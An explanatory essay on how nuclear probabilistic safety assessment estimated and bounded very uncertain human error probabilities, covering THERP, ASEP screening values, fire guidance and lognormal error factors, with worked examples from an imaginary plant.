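# How Probabilistic Safety Assessment Coped with Very Uncertain Human Error Probabilities

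## How a reactor safety assessment uses human error probabilities

Probabilistic safety assessment (PSA) is a way of estimating how often a complicated plant, usually a nuclear power plant, will have a serious accident. Engineers list the events that could start an accident, work out which further failures would let it damage the reactor core, and combine the frequencies and probabilities of these events and failures into one accident frequency for the plant. US sources call the method probabilistic risk assessment (PRA).

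Some of the failures in a PSA are human errors, such as an operator opening a valve too late or a maintenance worker leaving one shut. Human reliability analysis is the part of a PSA that estimates the human error probability (HEP), the probability that a person or crew fails at a defined task when it is required. Engineers can count how often pumps and valves fail in service, but there has never been much data on operators in rare emergencies, so the evidence for HEPs has always been weak. Analysts used HEPs anyway and developed ways to handle the uncertainty. For example, they made their first estimates deliberately high, set minimum values for combined errors, and compared risks when they could not vouch for the absolute figures. People who assess AI models now have a similar difficulty, because they want a probability that a model will misbehave and have little evidence to base it on.

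### Event trees, fault trees and cutsets

A reactor's fuel keeps giving off heat after the reactor shuts down, so water has to keep flowing past it. Suppose the normal supply of cooling water stops. The backup pumps should start automatically; if they do not, the operators should line up another source of water by hand. An event tree is a diagram of these events that forks wherever something can either work or fail. Each route through the forks is an accident sequence, and it ends with either a safe reactor or a damaged core. To get the frequency of a sequence, the analyst multiplies the frequency of the initiating event (here, the loss of the normal water supply), say once in ten years, by the probability of each failure along the route.

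The analyst often has to work out the probability at a fork by drawing a fault tree, which starts from the failure of a whole system and traces its possible causes down to single components. Suppose two backup pumps draw through one shared valve, and either pump supplies enough water. The system fails if the valve sticks shut or both pumps fail. If each pump fails 3 times in 100 and the valve sticks once in 10,000, the system fails with probability 0.0001 + (0.03 × 0.03) = 0.001.

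The analyst can now list the cutsets from both drawings. A cutset is a set of failures that together cause the accident, but would not if any one of them were removed. The example has two. The first consists of the lost water supply, the stuck valve and the operators' failure to find other water. The second has the two failed pumps instead of the stuck valve. The analyst multiplies together the numbers for the failures in each cutset, then adds up the results for the whole plant. The sum is the core damage frequency (core melt frequency in older reports), which is the expected number of core damage accidents per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). Adding double-counts the occasions when two cutsets happen together, but this matters little when all the numbers are small. In a plant safety report from EDF Energy, commercial software links the fault trees to the event trees and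 calculates the core damage frequency per reactor-year.

HEPs enter both the fault trees and the event trees, and the calculation treats them like the failure probabilities of components. A worker who leaves a valve shut after maintenance disables part of a backup system long before anyone needs it, and that error goes into the fault tree alongside hardware failures such as a stuck valve. The operators' failure to find another source of water during the emergency is a separate branch in the event tree.

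A real model contains many such errors. *Risk Sensitivity to Human Error in the LaSalle PRA* (Wong, Higgins and colleagues, 1990), a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, examined the model of a boiling water reactor. The plant's analysts started with about 3,500 failure events, 240 of them human errors. After they discarded the less important events and Wong and colleagues excluded earthquakes, 83 human errors remained in the accident sequences. All but four were errors made during an accident.

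*A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983) describes an exchange between two groups. System analysts first identify the points where people affect the safety systems. Human reliability analysts then define the possible errors, estimate a probability for each and return the estimates to the system analysts, usually more than once as the model changes. Bell and Swain assume that everyone at the plant intends to act in its best interests, and they exclude sabotage. Most of the errors they consider are failures to follow an instruction correctly. Analysts only occasionally consider an operator doing something that no procedure called for.

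### How the method reached reactors

In the 1950s nobody could measure how often large reactors have catastrophic accidents, because there were few reactors and no such accidents. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a very bad one might kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of damage. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the government body then in charge of nuclear power, polled experts on how likely this was and settled on about one chance in a million per reactor-year. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the AEC conceded that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

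The tools for doing better than a poll came from several places. NRC staff credit F. R. Farmer, a British safety specialist, with introducing in the early 1960s the idea of basing reactor safety on the reliability of the equipment that limits an accident's consequences. In a comment on the NRC's 2011 blog post *The Reactor Safety Study*, a British engineer recalled drawing the diagrams that Americans later called event trees in 1968, and adding up the frequencies of their end points to get a risk for the whole plant. This is one man's memory after four decades, but the method he describes is the one used today. Fault trees came from NASA and the aircraft manufacturers, which by 1971 had versions that would work for reactors. NRC historians think the meltdown odds calculated from these trees were realistic only where engineers had enough data and could imagine enough of what might go wrong.

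The AEC combined the two kinds of tree in the *Reactor Safety Study*, known by its report number, WASH-1400. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed the study, which began in 1972, took three years and about 70 man-years of work, and cost about four million dollars. The newly created NRC published it in October 1975. According to the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), the team had to estimate the risks because the fifty or so commercial plants then running had never had an accident with a significant release of radioactivity. The NRC counts the study as the first full-scope use of PRA, although a 1978 review criticized the team for stating its results too confidently.

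The human part of the study grew out of work on nuclear weapons. In 1962 Alan Swain of Sandia Laboratories, a weapons laboratory in New Mexico, presented an early version of THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. He and his colleagues spent the rest of the decade collecting error data, mainly on weapons assembly (Boring, 2012, *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis*). In 1969 Swain discussed reactors with Jens Rasmussen, a Danish researcher (not the Rasmussen who directed WASH-1400). Swain and his Sandia colleague Henry Guttmann then did the human reliability analysis for WASH-1400.

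That report printed only summaries of their analyses, and readers had trouble seeing how the pair had reached their HEPs, so a handbook was written to remedy this. *Summary of Project to Develop Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (Swain, 1978) described two years of work on it. A draft for comment, *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980), came out in October 1980 with tables of HEPs for several dozen kinds of task. The final version followed in August 1983, but analysts were already using the draft. In *Research Information Letter No. 140*, a 1984 memorandum, Minogue, the head of the NRC's research office, counted at least 20 American PRAs and eight foreign ones that had used the draft as a reference.

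An analyst who follows THERP breaks a task into steps, such as reading an instruction, finding the right switch and turning it the right way. The analyst looks up a basic HEP for each step in the tables and adjusts it for what Swain and Guttmann call performance shaping factors, which are conditions that make people better or worse at the task. In the draft, for example, moderately high stress doubles the HEP of an experienced worker following a step-by-step procedure, and multiplies it by five if the task requires continual interaction and decisions. The analyst then allows for the chance that one error makes the next more likely, and for the chance that somebody notices an error and corrects it.

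The last allowance can have no effect. Swain and Guttmann put the probability that a maintenance worker forgets to reopen an untagged valve at 0.05. They estimate that a supervisor will wrongly believe the valve has been reopened 90% of the time. The product is 0.045, which they round up to 0.05, so the supervisor gets no credit. They did this deliberately because an analyst who gave such credit freely would conclude that supervisors catch most critical errors.

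### Where the numbers came from

Swain and Guttmann drew on six kinds of evidence and ranked them by how closely they resembled work in a nuclear plant. Plant records came first, followed by training simulators, process industries such as oil refining, comparable jobs in other industries and the armed forces, experiments on real industrial tasks, and university experiments on artificial tasks. They wrote that the more closely a source resembled plant work, the less data on human error probabilities it generally offered.

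Nuclear plants had hardly any data for estimating human error probabilities. Operators had to report safety-related events to the NRC, but a probability requires counts of both errors and opportunities for error, and the reports contained neither. Nobody recorded how often workers did the same job correctly, or which errors a colleague caught before they caused an event. Simulators were used almost entirely for training. The two authors therefore turned to other sources. They based their estimates for certain calibration errors on measurement work in the weapons industry, and took their probability of 0.01 for failing to join a connector properly from years of weapons assembly records. Reliability analysts for weapon systems had long used 0.01 as a standard figure for almost any single human action, knowing that it was often too high.

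The HEP for reading a dial shows how laboratory results were adapted for reactors. In a 1958 study, Murrell and colleagues had British naval petty officers read power meters. At 30 inches, about the distance at which a reactor operator stands, the sailors made 60 errors in 2,520 readings, a rate of 0.024. The study counted any reading more than one digit out as an error, but such small slips seldom matter in a control room. Guttmann had found in other work that doubling the tolerance cut errors by more than a factor of ten, and dividing the naval result by ten gives 0.0024. Swain and Guttmann entered 0.003, the value they had already used in WASH-1400, to allow for people who read a meter from further away. Each step is reasonable, but the measured error rate is eight times the value in the table, and the difference rests on judgment about how the two situations differ.

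Other entries did not start from a measured number. Swain and Guttmann estimated the probability that plant workers would not use an available written procedure at 0.3 for maintenance, with a range from 0.05 to 0.9, and at 0.05 for the control room. They also assumed that people who have to tick off a checklist misuse it half the time, and noted that some reviewers thought even this was too optimistic. They wrote that there were "no objective data to back up these estimates", which rested on their experience. Some related evidence came from a set of plant event reports, in which 37% of the maintenance tasks had been done without a written procedure. However, the reports covered only jobs that had led to an event, and they did not show whether a procedure had been available.

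The 1980 draft gives no HEP for errors of judgment, in which the operator sees the right readings but draws the wrong conclusion, because there were too few cases to estimate one. The 1983 handbook does estimate the probability that a crew correctly diagnoses what is wrong, although Bell and Swain wrote that year that there was still relatively little information on errors of thought.

Swain and Guttmann called the reliance on judgment "a regrettable state of affairs", but they thought approximations were adequate for most purposes if the user kept the wide uncertainty in mind. Where they were unsure, they tried to err towards high values. Minogue, passing on the final handbook, also advised using the HEPs with caution, since they were primarily "derived data" and users might think them more precise than they were. Decades later Swain told Boring that the tables were "not written in stone",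 and that he had been disappointed by the failure to collect better data.

Part of the reason is that small probabilities take many trials to measure. In a discussion that Boring quotes, Julius Persensky, who led human factors research at the NRC, said that such rare errors hardly ever turn up in an experiment of ordinary size. If the true HEP is 0.001, a thousand trials will produce one error on average, and more than a third of the time they will produce none.

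### Five sources of uncertainty

In their LaSalle study, Wong and colleagues took from an NRC manual a list of five reasons why an HEP may be wrong or may vary. The first is lack of data. The second is that models of human performance are inexact. Wong and colleagues complained that the theory behind the models is thin and that a PRA often treats a whole chain of activities as a single event. For example, a model may assign one probability to "repair of the diesel generator", though the event covers many different faults and repairs.

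The third source is differences between tasks, which arise when the analyst applies an HEP from one task to a similar one, or takes it from another plant or industry. The dial-reading value is an example. The fourth is the analyst, whose skill and methods affect the result. Wong and colleagues thought this was generally the least important of the five sources. Jens Rasmussen seems to have worried about it more, since he compared the handbook to a surgery manual for a ship's captain, who can do quite a lot with it but sometimes needs a surgeon. The fifth is differences among the personnel, who vary in skill and training and in how tired or frightened they are at the time.

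More data, better models and better analysts would narrow the first four, but not the fifth. Even if the analyst knew the average HEP exactly, people would still differ from one another, and the same operator would still do better on some days than on others. A single range around an HEP usually has to cover both ignorance and real variation, and the reader cannot tell how much of it comes from each.

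### An imaginary plant

How much a poor HEP affects the total depends on where it appears in the sum. The example below is a plant small enough to work out by hand, with four accident sequences and four human errors, H1 to H4. The numbers are invented, and 1e-6 means one in a million.

| Sequence | What happens | Calculation | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The normal water supply stops, the backup pumps fail, and the operators fail to line up other water (H1) | 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01 | 1e-6 |
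| B | A pipe leaks, the operators fail to switch the pumps over to recirculated water (H2), and they fail to refill the tank that the pumps have been emptying (H3) | 0.01 × 0.005 × 0.02 | 1e-6 |
| C | Hardware failures alone damage the core | none | 3e-6 |
| D | A common upset occurs, several separate safety systems fail at once, and the operators fail at a last-resort action (H4) | 0.1 × 0.000001 × 0.01 | 1e-9 |

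The first number in each calculation is the frequency of the initiating event. In sequence A, 0.001 is the failure probability of the pump system from the fault tree above, so A combines the two cutsets found there. The human error probabilities are H1 = 0.01, H2 = 0.005, H3 = 0.02 and H4 = 0.01. The total core damage frequency is 5.0e-6 per year, or about one accident in 200,000 reactor-years. Sequence D is too small to affect the rounded total.

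With the HEPs left as letters, the same sum is

total = (1e-4 × H1) + (0.01 × H2 × H3) + 3e-6 + (1e-7 × H4).

If three of the HEPs are fixed, the total changes linearly with the fourth. An error either happens in a given accident or does not, so its probability appears at most once in any cutset. If the failures are also independent, changing one HEP does not change any other number in the model. For any HEP H, the total therefore has the form a × H + b, where b is the combined frequency of the cutsets that do not contain the error, and a is the combined frequency the cutsets containing it would have if the error were certain. This holds for a model with thousands of cutsets as well as for one with four sequences.

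For H1, the slope a is 1e-4 and b is 4.0e-6. If the true value of H1 is 0.02 instead of 0.01, the total is 6.0e-6. If it is 0.1, the total is 1.4e-5, nearly three times the original figure. The same tenfold error in H4 adds less than 1% to the total, even though the two actions have the same HEP in the model and an analyst might know equally little about both. The effect is smaller because the slope for H4 is only 1e-7.

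The total is linear in each HEP only when the others are held fixed. Doubling H2 adds 1e-6 to the total, and so does doubling H3, but doubling both adds 3e-6 because they are multiplied together in sequence B. Sequence B also depends most on the assumption that the errors are independent. The same crew has to do both tasks, perhaps within the same hour, and if whatever made them miss the first also makes them more likely to miss the second, then 0.005 × 0.02 is too low.

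## Screening values: starting with a deliberately high error probability

To estimate one HEP carefully, an analyst talks to operators and trainers and, if possible, watches crews attempt the task on a simulator. Doing this for every human error in a PSA would take a lot of work, and many of the errors matter as little as H4 does in the imaginary plant. The analyst wants to spend time only on the errors that matter, but must first give every error some HEP and solve the model to find out which those are.

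A screening value is a deliberately high human error probability (HEP) that the analyst assigns before studying the task. A nominal value is the HEP that a method gives as its realistic estimate. The analyst puts a screening value on every human error, solves the model and looks for accident sequences that are still too rare to matter. Realistic HEPs would only make these sequences rarer, so the human errors in them need no more work. The analyst then studies the remaining errors in detail, replaces their screening values with nominal ones and solves the model again.

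### Why ignorance can be harmless

Sequence D of the imaginary plant has a frequency of 1e-7 × H4 per year. H4 cannot exceed 1, so even if the operators always fail, the sequence's frequency is at most 1e-7 per year, or 2% of the plant's total of 5.0e-6. An analyst who knows nothing about H4 can set it to 1, see that the total rises only to 5.1e-6, and work on H1, H2 and H3 instead.

This argument needs no data on operators, which made it very useful to analysts who had hardly any. But the limit of 1e-7 on sequence D comes from the frequency of the initiating event and the probability that the safety systems fail together, so if the analyst has set either too low, the limit is too low as well. The analyst also has to add up the limits of all the sequences that drop out, because a hundred sequences like D could together contribute 1e-5 per year, twice the total for the whole plant.

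Only a screening value of 1 gives an upper limit on a sequence's frequency that holds whatever the operators do. If the analyst uses 0.1, the limit holds only when the true HEP is 0.1 or lower. Lower screening values remove more sequences and save more work, but they make the analyst more likely to drop an important one.

### The values analysts use

The best-known source of screening values is ASEP, a shortened version of THERP written for system analysts (Swain, 1987, *Accident Sequence Evaluation Program*). It has one screening procedure and one nominal procedure for errors before an accident, such as leaving a valve shut after maintenance, and another pair for errors during an accident. The user estimates how long the operators need to respond, judges a few factors such as stress, and reads the HEPs from tables and curves (Liao, Bone and colleagues, 2012, *Challenges in Human Reliability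 Analysis (HRA)*).

GE Nuclear Energy's *Sensitivity Analysis of HEPs in the ABWR PRA*, a study of a new reactor design, takes some of these values from ASEP. For an error before an accident, ASEP gives a basic HEP of 0.03, which an analyst can multiply by 0.1 if a later check is likely to reveal the mistake. For errors during an accident, ASEP has curves for the probability that the crew has not yet worked out what is wrong, which falls as the available time increases. With 30 minutes available, the probability is 0.01.

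The NRC's *Good Practices for Implementing Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (2005) endorses no particular method but recommends minimum screening values. The minimum is 0.01 for an error before an accident, when people are usually doing familiar work without stress, and generally 0.1 for an error during one, although analysts sometimes use 0.5. Because one error can make another more likely, the combined probability of several errors in one sequence also has a minimum, which is 0.005 before the accident and 0.05 during it. These minimums are meant to ensure that a later detailed analysis never produces a higher HEP than the screening value. The 0.01 minimum may be too low for a maintenance error that nobody checks, since ASEP's basic HEP is 0.03.

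Screening values need to be higher for fires, because a fire can fill rooms with smoke, set off false alarms and occupy people whom the control room crew would otherwise call on. *EPRI/NRC-RES Fire PRA Methodology for Nuclear Power Facilities* (2005), a joint work of the NRC and the Electric Power Research Institute, gives screening values for four situations.

| Situation | Screening value |
|---|---|
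| The fire is no harder on the crew and the safety equipment than an accident already in the model | 10 times the existing HEP |
| The same, except that the fire causes false signals or unwanted equipment movements in one of the duplicate sets of safety equipment | 0.1 or 10 times the existing HEP, whichever is greater |
| The error is new to the model, or the fire changes the task substantially | 1 if the operators must act within about an hour; 0.1 if they can act later, with the fire out and plenty of time |
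| The crew has to leave the control room | 1 |

An analyst who finds it too much work to sort the errors into these groups may assign 1 to all of them. The tenfold increase is the weakest of the rules, because any mistake in the old value carries over to the new one. If the existing HEP is 0.001 and the true one is 0.02 even without a fire, multiplying by ten gives 0.01, which is still too low. EPRI and NRC concede that the values have no "direct empirical basis". The values rest mainly on experience, including what analysts had traditionally used and accepted.

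Cooper, Hill and colleagues (2011) point out in *Updates to EPRI/NRC-RES Fire HRA Guidelines* that the 2005 fire guidance also had no method for the second half of the procedure, working out realistic HEPs under fire conditions. The two organisations started work on one in 2007 and published a draft in December 2009, which added an intermediate stage where analysts find HEPs by following flowcharts. Before the draft, analysts had to adapt a general method to fires or leave the screening values in place.

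Some actions are so difficult that even a screening value is too low. Liao and colleagues report simulator trials of a steam generator tube break in which all seven crews who faced one particular action failed at it. A team of analysts using ASEP had given the action a nominal HEP of 0.025, after assuming that a crew following its emergency procedures had nothing left to diagnose. The NRC's minimum screening value of 0.1 would also have been too low, since it implies a one in ten million chance of seven failures in a row. An analyst who uses a value below 1 therefore has to know enough about the task to recognise that it is not one of the very hard ones.

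### What happens when high values stay in the model

A total calculated with screening values should not be read as an estimate of the risk. The table shows the imaginary plant with its realistic HEPs and with all four set to 0.5.

| Sequence | Realistic HEPs: frequency per year | Share | All HEPs at 0.5: frequency per year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (one human error) | 1e-6 | 20% | 5e-5 | 2% |
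| B (two human errors) | 1e-6 | 20% | 2.5e-3 | 98% |
| C (hardware only) | 3e-6 | 60% | 3e-6 | 0.1% |
| D (one human error) | 1e-9 | 0.02% | 5e-8 | 0.002% |
| Total | 5.0e-6 | | 2.6e-3 | |

The total is about 500 times too high, but the change in the shares does more harm. Sequence B contains two human errors. The screening values multiply one by 100 and the other by 25, so the sequence's frequency rises by a factor of 2,500. Sequence C has no human errors, so its frequency does not change. A plant manager who trusted the right-hand columns would spend the whole safety budget on the two operator actions in B and ignore the hardware failures that cause most of the actual risk. The analyst also has to judge sequences by their frequency rather than by their share of the inflated total, because a rule to drop everything below 1% would remove C.

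Replacing only some of the screening values can still distort the ranking. If the analyst estimates realistic HEPs for H2 and H3 but leaves H1 at 0.5, the total falls to 5.4e-5 and sequence A makes up 93% of it. The ranking is correct only when H1 also has a realistic value, and H4 can then stay at 0.5 because it adds just 1% to the total. The NRC warns that screening values can "focus the risk on inappropriate human actions" and asks for detailed analysis of every human error that contributes significantly.

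It also asks analysts to recheck the dropped errors whenever they use the model for a new question. Suppose the owner of the imaginary plant wants to test the safety systems less often, and this makes their joint failure in sequence D 100 times more likely. The limit on D rises from 1e-7 to 1e-5, so H4 is no longer negligible.

Much smaller exaggerations can change a ranking when two risks are close. El-Shanawany's *Propagating Uncertainty in Phenomenological Analysis into Probabilistic Safety Analysis* describes a gas-cooled reactor whose operators must inject nitrogen if some control rods fail to drop. A cautious analyst assumes they have three hours and assigns an HEP of 0.001, which makes their failure the largest contributor in a small fault tree, just ahead of a stuck valve. They would probably have much longer. When El-Shanawany spread the available time over 3 to 24 hours, he calculated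 an average HEP of 0.00065, though his results table has 0.00044. Either figure makes the valve the largest contributor. He chose the formula linking time to error for its simplicity, not from research on operators, so the example shows that the effect can occur but not how common it is.

### A design assessment that kept its screening values

GE Nuclear Energy deliberately left screening values in the PRA of its advanced boiling water reactor (ABWR), because detailed estimates take a lot of work and remain uncertain. For example, the engineers used an error probability of 0.1 wherever operators had to back up an automatic system with a simple action in the control room. One such action was starting the high-pressure cooling pumps by hand, for which the ASEP curves suggested 0.01.

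The engineers then tested how much the HEPs affected the core damage frequency. They doubled the probabilities of the 15 human errors with the greatest potential effect all at once, which raised the core damage frequency by 58.94%. Next they multiplied each probability by four, one at a time, which they considered enough to cover the upper end of its uncertainty range. Five of the errors each added more than 1% to the core damage frequency, and the failure to start the high-pressure pumps added 47.9%. The other ten added less than half a percent each, and multiplying all ten by four together added only 2.33%, so the engineers concluded that these had little influence. Four of the five larger contributors happen during an accident, and for these they said that operators must have clear indications, controls within reach in the control room, written procedures and simulator training.

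The test was a sensible way to find out where better estimates would be wasted, but its result depends on the factor of four. GE Nuclear Energy describes its HEPs as conservative screening values, yet some of the ten are very low. The HEP for miscalibrating the water level sensors in all four divisions of the safety system is 0.00002. The engineers calculated that the core damage frequency would be 25.8 times higher if this error were certain. Because the core damage frequency is linear in each HEP, raising this one to 0.01, the NRC's later minimum for a screening value, would add about 25%, so the error is minor only if the very low HEP is roughly right.

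The engineers made no runs with lower HEPs. They expected realistic values to reduce the total by "a small amount" and perhaps change the ranking, but doubted that any basic conclusion would change. Their figures allow a partial check for one error, the failure to start the high-pressure pumps by hand. Accidents involving this error made up 16% of the core damage frequency, more than for any other human error. With ASEP's 0.01 in place of 0.1, the total would fall by about 14% and their share would fall to about 2%, so the error ranked first among human errors largely because of its screening value.

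### How nominal estimates compared with examination results

Analysts who replace a screening value often use a nominal value from ASEP. Swain meant even the nominal values to be somewhat high, to allow for causes of error the analyst had not considered. In *A Limited Assessment of the ASEP Human Reliability Analysis Procedure* (1995), Gore, Dukelow and colleagues at the Pacific Northwest Laboratory tested whether the values were high, using results from the simulator examinations that licensed American operators take to requalify.

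The examination reports covered 4,071 critical tasks, each performed by an individual operator and marked by an examiner. The operators failed only 45 of them, or 1.1%. The researchers had planned to sort the tasks into categories and calculate a failure rate for each, but 45 failures were too few for that. Instead, they asked licence examiners to apply ASEP to the tasks and compared the estimates with the observed failures. The examiners assessed a random sample of 162 tasks, to represent the whole set, and all 45 failed tasks. The reports left out some details that ASEP requires, so the examiners supplied them from their own experience.

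On average the nominal HEPs were about twice the observed failure rate. Gore and colleagues could reject, at a significance level near 1%, the hypothesis that the estimates were unrelated to the true failure probabilities. But when they grouped the tasks by the size of the estimate, they found that the margin Swain intended was considerable for large HEPs and little or none for small ones, which are the most likely to lead an analyst to decide that a task needs no more attention.

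This study tested ASEP's nominal values, so it provides no evidence on whether the screening values are high enough. It also tested individuals rather than crews, whose members can catch one another's mistakes. The researchers did not study whether operators perform the same way in an examination as in a real accident, and operators under examination at least expect something to go wrong. Even under these conditions, an analyst could not have treated a small nominal HEP as an upper limit and would have had to allow for the uncertainty separately.

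## Lognormal distributions and error factors

Swain and Guttmann gave most of their HEPs with a range. Their 1980 draft gives 0.003 (0.001 to 0.01) for a mistake in preparing a tag, the label workers hang on a valve that is out of its normal position. Analysts carry such a range through a PSA by turning it into a probability distribution for the HEP, usually lognormal.

An HEP is itself a probability, and a distribution over it records how plausible the analyst finds each possible value. For example, an analyst's best guess may be that crews fail at a task once in 100 attempts, though once in 30 or once in 300 would not be surprising. Draft NRC guidance quoted in EPRI's *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008) describes such distributions as the analysts' "degree of belief" in the values. In a Monte Carlo calculation, software draws one value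 from each distribution, solves the model, and repeats this thousands of times, which produces a distribution for the core damage frequency instead of a single figure.

### From the error factor to the mean

A quantity has a lognormal distribution if its logarithm follows the normal, bell-shaped curve. The distribution is symmetric under multiplication, so the true value is as likely to be more than three times the median as less than a third of it. This suits numbers that people know only to within some factor, such as three.

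Two numbers fix the curve. One is the median m. The other is σ, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm, but analysts usually state the spread as an error factor (EF), which is the 95th percentile divided by the median. The 95th percentile of a normal curve lies 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, so

ln(m × EF) = ln(m) + 1.645σ, which gives σ = ln(EF) / 1.645.

By symmetry the 5th percentile is m / EF. The mean is

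mean = m × exp(σ² / 2).

The mean is higher than the median because the upper half of the curve stretches much further than the lower half. With a median of 0.01 and an EF of 10, the 95th percentile is 0.09 above the median and the 5th percentile only 0.009 below it.

| Error factor | σ | Mean divided by median | Chance that the true value is below the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.25 | 63% |
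| 10 | 1.40 | 2.7 | 76% |
| 30 | 2.07 | 8.5 | 85% |

NRC guidance that EPRI quotes tells plant owners to compare mean values with the agency's numerical limits. An analyst who becomes less sure of an HEP and widens the error factor without moving the median raises the mean, and therefore reports a higher risk. At an EF of 30, the analyst thinks there is an 85% chance that the reported figure is too high.

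It also matters whether the number in a table is a median or a mean. The imaginary plant has a core damage frequency of 5.0e-6 per year if its four HEPs are means. If they are medians with an EF of 10, and the errors are independent, its mean core damage frequency is 1.3e-5 per year.

### Two entries from the handbook

The tagging entry fits the lognormal well. With a median of 0.003 and an EF of 3, the 5th percentile is 0.001, the 95th is 0.009 and the mean is 0.00375. Swain and Guttmann printed 0.01 instead of 0.009. Fitting the curve to the two printed bounds and ignoring the 0.003 gives a median of 0.0032 and a mean of 0.0040. The 8% increase in the mean makes no practical difference.

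Other entries do not fit a lognormal distribution. The HEP for joining a connector badly is 0.01 (0.005 to 0.05), so the lower bound is half the estimate and the upper bound is five times it. No lognormal distribution has these three numbers as its 5th percentile, median and 95th percentile, so the analyst has to give one of them up.

| What the analyst keeps | Median | EF | 5th to 95th percentile | Mean |
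|---|---|---|---|---|
| The estimate and the lower bound | 0.01 | 2 | 0.005 to 0.02 | 0.011 |
| The estimate and the upper bound | 0.01 | 5 | 0.002 to 0.05 | 0.016 |
| Both bounds | 0.016 | 3.2 | 0.005 to 0.05 | 0.020 |

The means differ by almost a factor of two. Swain and Guttmann made the bounds of such entries uneven on purpose, because they often thought an estimate was more likely to be far too low than far too high. The final edition of 1983 lists a single error factor beside most HEPs, which removes the difficulty but also discards the information in the uneven bounds.

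The draft gives general guidelines for tasks with no range of their own. For an HEP below 0.001, the analyst divides by 10 to get the lower bound and multiplies by 10 to get the upper bound. For an HEP between 0.001 and 0.01, the factor is 3. Above 0.01, the lower bound is a fifth of the HEP and the upper bound is two to five times the HEP. If the operator has to respond continually to changing readings, the factor is 10 in both directions whatever the HEP. No lower bound may go below 5e-5. That limit comes from weapons production, where the lowest recorded error rate was about 3e-5, for a very small act such as leaving a component off a circuit board.

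### Why Swain and Guttmann chose this curve

Their argument for the lognormal concerned differences between people. Laboratory experimenters make tasks hard so that they will see enough errors to count, and scores on hard tasks often roughly follow a normal curve. Nearly all skilled workers doing familiar jobs make few errors, so most of their error rates bunch near the low end and a few trail off towards higher values.

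The evidence that human error probabilities were lognormally distributed was modest. Swain analysed human performance data in 1967 and found roughly lognormal curves for simple tasks and curves closer to normal for complicated ones. A British study of a nuclear plant found that the times people took to respond to a simulated alarm were lognormally distributed, and Jens Rasmussen's group found a similar distribution at Danish research reactors. But the reactor studies measured response times, which can be lognormally distributed even if error probabilities are not.

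To set the width of the curve, Swain and Guttmann started from the work of the psychologist David Wechsler, who had compared workers in jobs such as typing, sewing and assembling radio tubes. After excluding the top and bottom 0.1%, he found that the best performers generally did three to five times as well as the worst, and that the ratio was usually closer to two in production work. Wechsler measured output and warned that errors might follow a different pattern. In 1962, L. W. Rook of Sandia checked this against six months of defect records from a large electronics plant and also found a ratio of about two. Swain and Guttmann assumed slightly more variation among reactor staff, with the 95th percentile four times the 5th. The error factor (EF) is the square root of this ratio, so it is 2, and σ is 0.42. They called the resulting curve "merely suggestive".

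They also thought that the choice of distribution hardly mattered. In a section headed "Relative Unimportance of Assumed Distributions", they cited a calculation that W. E. Vesely had made for WASH-1400. He tried different distributions for the human error probabilities and found no material difference in the predicted unavailability of safety systems. They suggested that a well-designed system offers so many chances to catch a mistake that no single error has much effect. But they warned that a very different distribution, such as an exponential, might change the answer, and they recommended a sensitivity analysis to check.

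The choice between a normal and a lognormal distribution matters little for a single HEP with a modest range. A normal curve through the bounds 0.001 and 0.01 has a mean of 0.0055, against 0.0040 for the lognormal, and a difference of that size would change few decisions. The shape matters much more when the range is wide, when an HEP is large, or when two uncertain HEPs are multiplied together.

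### What the bounds stand for

The four-to-one range describes skilled people doing routine work. Swain and Guttmann widened it because reactor tasks are more varied and less routine, and because the analyst knows little about the particular plant and may start with the wrong estimate. They intended the printed bounds to be the 5th and 95th percentiles, but admitted that it was difficult to attach an exact probability to them.

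Their figures can be used to divide a printed range roughly into differences among people and ignorance of the average. If the two sources are independent and both lognormal, the squares of their σ values add. If differences among people have an EF of 2, the EF for ignorance of the average is about 2.3 in an entry with a total EF of 3, and about 9 in an entry with a total EF of 10. Nearly all the spread in the widest entries is therefore ignorance. The division depends on the four-to-one assumption, which nobody had tested on reactor operators.

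The method does not ensure that the range is wide enough, and the 1978 review of WASH-1400 found that the study's error bounds were understated. All seven simulator crews failed at an action for which the ASEP estimate was 0.025. With an EF of 10, the upper bound would have been 0.25, and even at that probability the chance of seven failures in a row would have been only about 1 in 16,000.

Comer, Seaver and colleagues (1984), in *Generating Human Reliability Estimates Using Expert Judgment*, had experts estimate HEPs and uncertainty bounds for tasks at boiling water reactors, and published values for 35 of them. The experts were consistent, and two ways of questioning them gave similar HEPs. But there were no actual error frequencies to compare with the HEPs, and experts who share a wrong assumption will agree with one another, so their agreement does not show that the estimates were accurate.

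### When one uncertain value serves for two errors

If two human errors appear in the same cutset, each with an error factor of 10, and the analyst's uncertainty about one is independent of the uncertainty about the other, the squares of the σ values add. The product of the two probabilities then has σ = 1.40 × √2 = 1.98 and an error factor of about 26. Multiplying the error factors would give 100, which is too wide because both estimates are unlikely to be far too low at once. The mean of the product is the product of the means.

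This changes if both HEPs come from the same source. An analyst might use one handbook estimate for the probability of leaving each of two valves shut. If that estimate is too low for one valve, it is too low for the other, and the Monte Carlo calculation should use the same drawn value for both. The product of the two HEPs is then the square of one uncertain number, and its mean is larger than the square of that number's mean. For instance, if an HEP is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.1, its mean is 0.0505 and the square of the mean is 0.0026, but the mean of the square is 0.0050.

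For a lognormal, the mean of the square is exp(σ²) times the square of the mean, a factor of 1.6 at an EF of 3, about 7 at an EF of 10 and about 72 at an EF of 30. EPRI calls this effect the state-of-knowledge correlation and illustrates it with a group of similar pumps whose failure probabilities come from the same data. Ignoring it makes the mean too low and the range around it too narrow.

In the imaginary plant, H2 and H3 are multiplied together in sequence B. The table shows the plant's total when both have an EF of 10, for the case where the analyst's errors about them are unrelated and the case where they always go in the same direction.

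| How the analyst reads the four HEPs | H2 and H3 uncertain separately | H2 and H3 uncertain together |
|---|---|---|
| As means | 5.0e-6 | 1.1e-5 |
| As medians | 1.3e-5 | 5.6e-5 |

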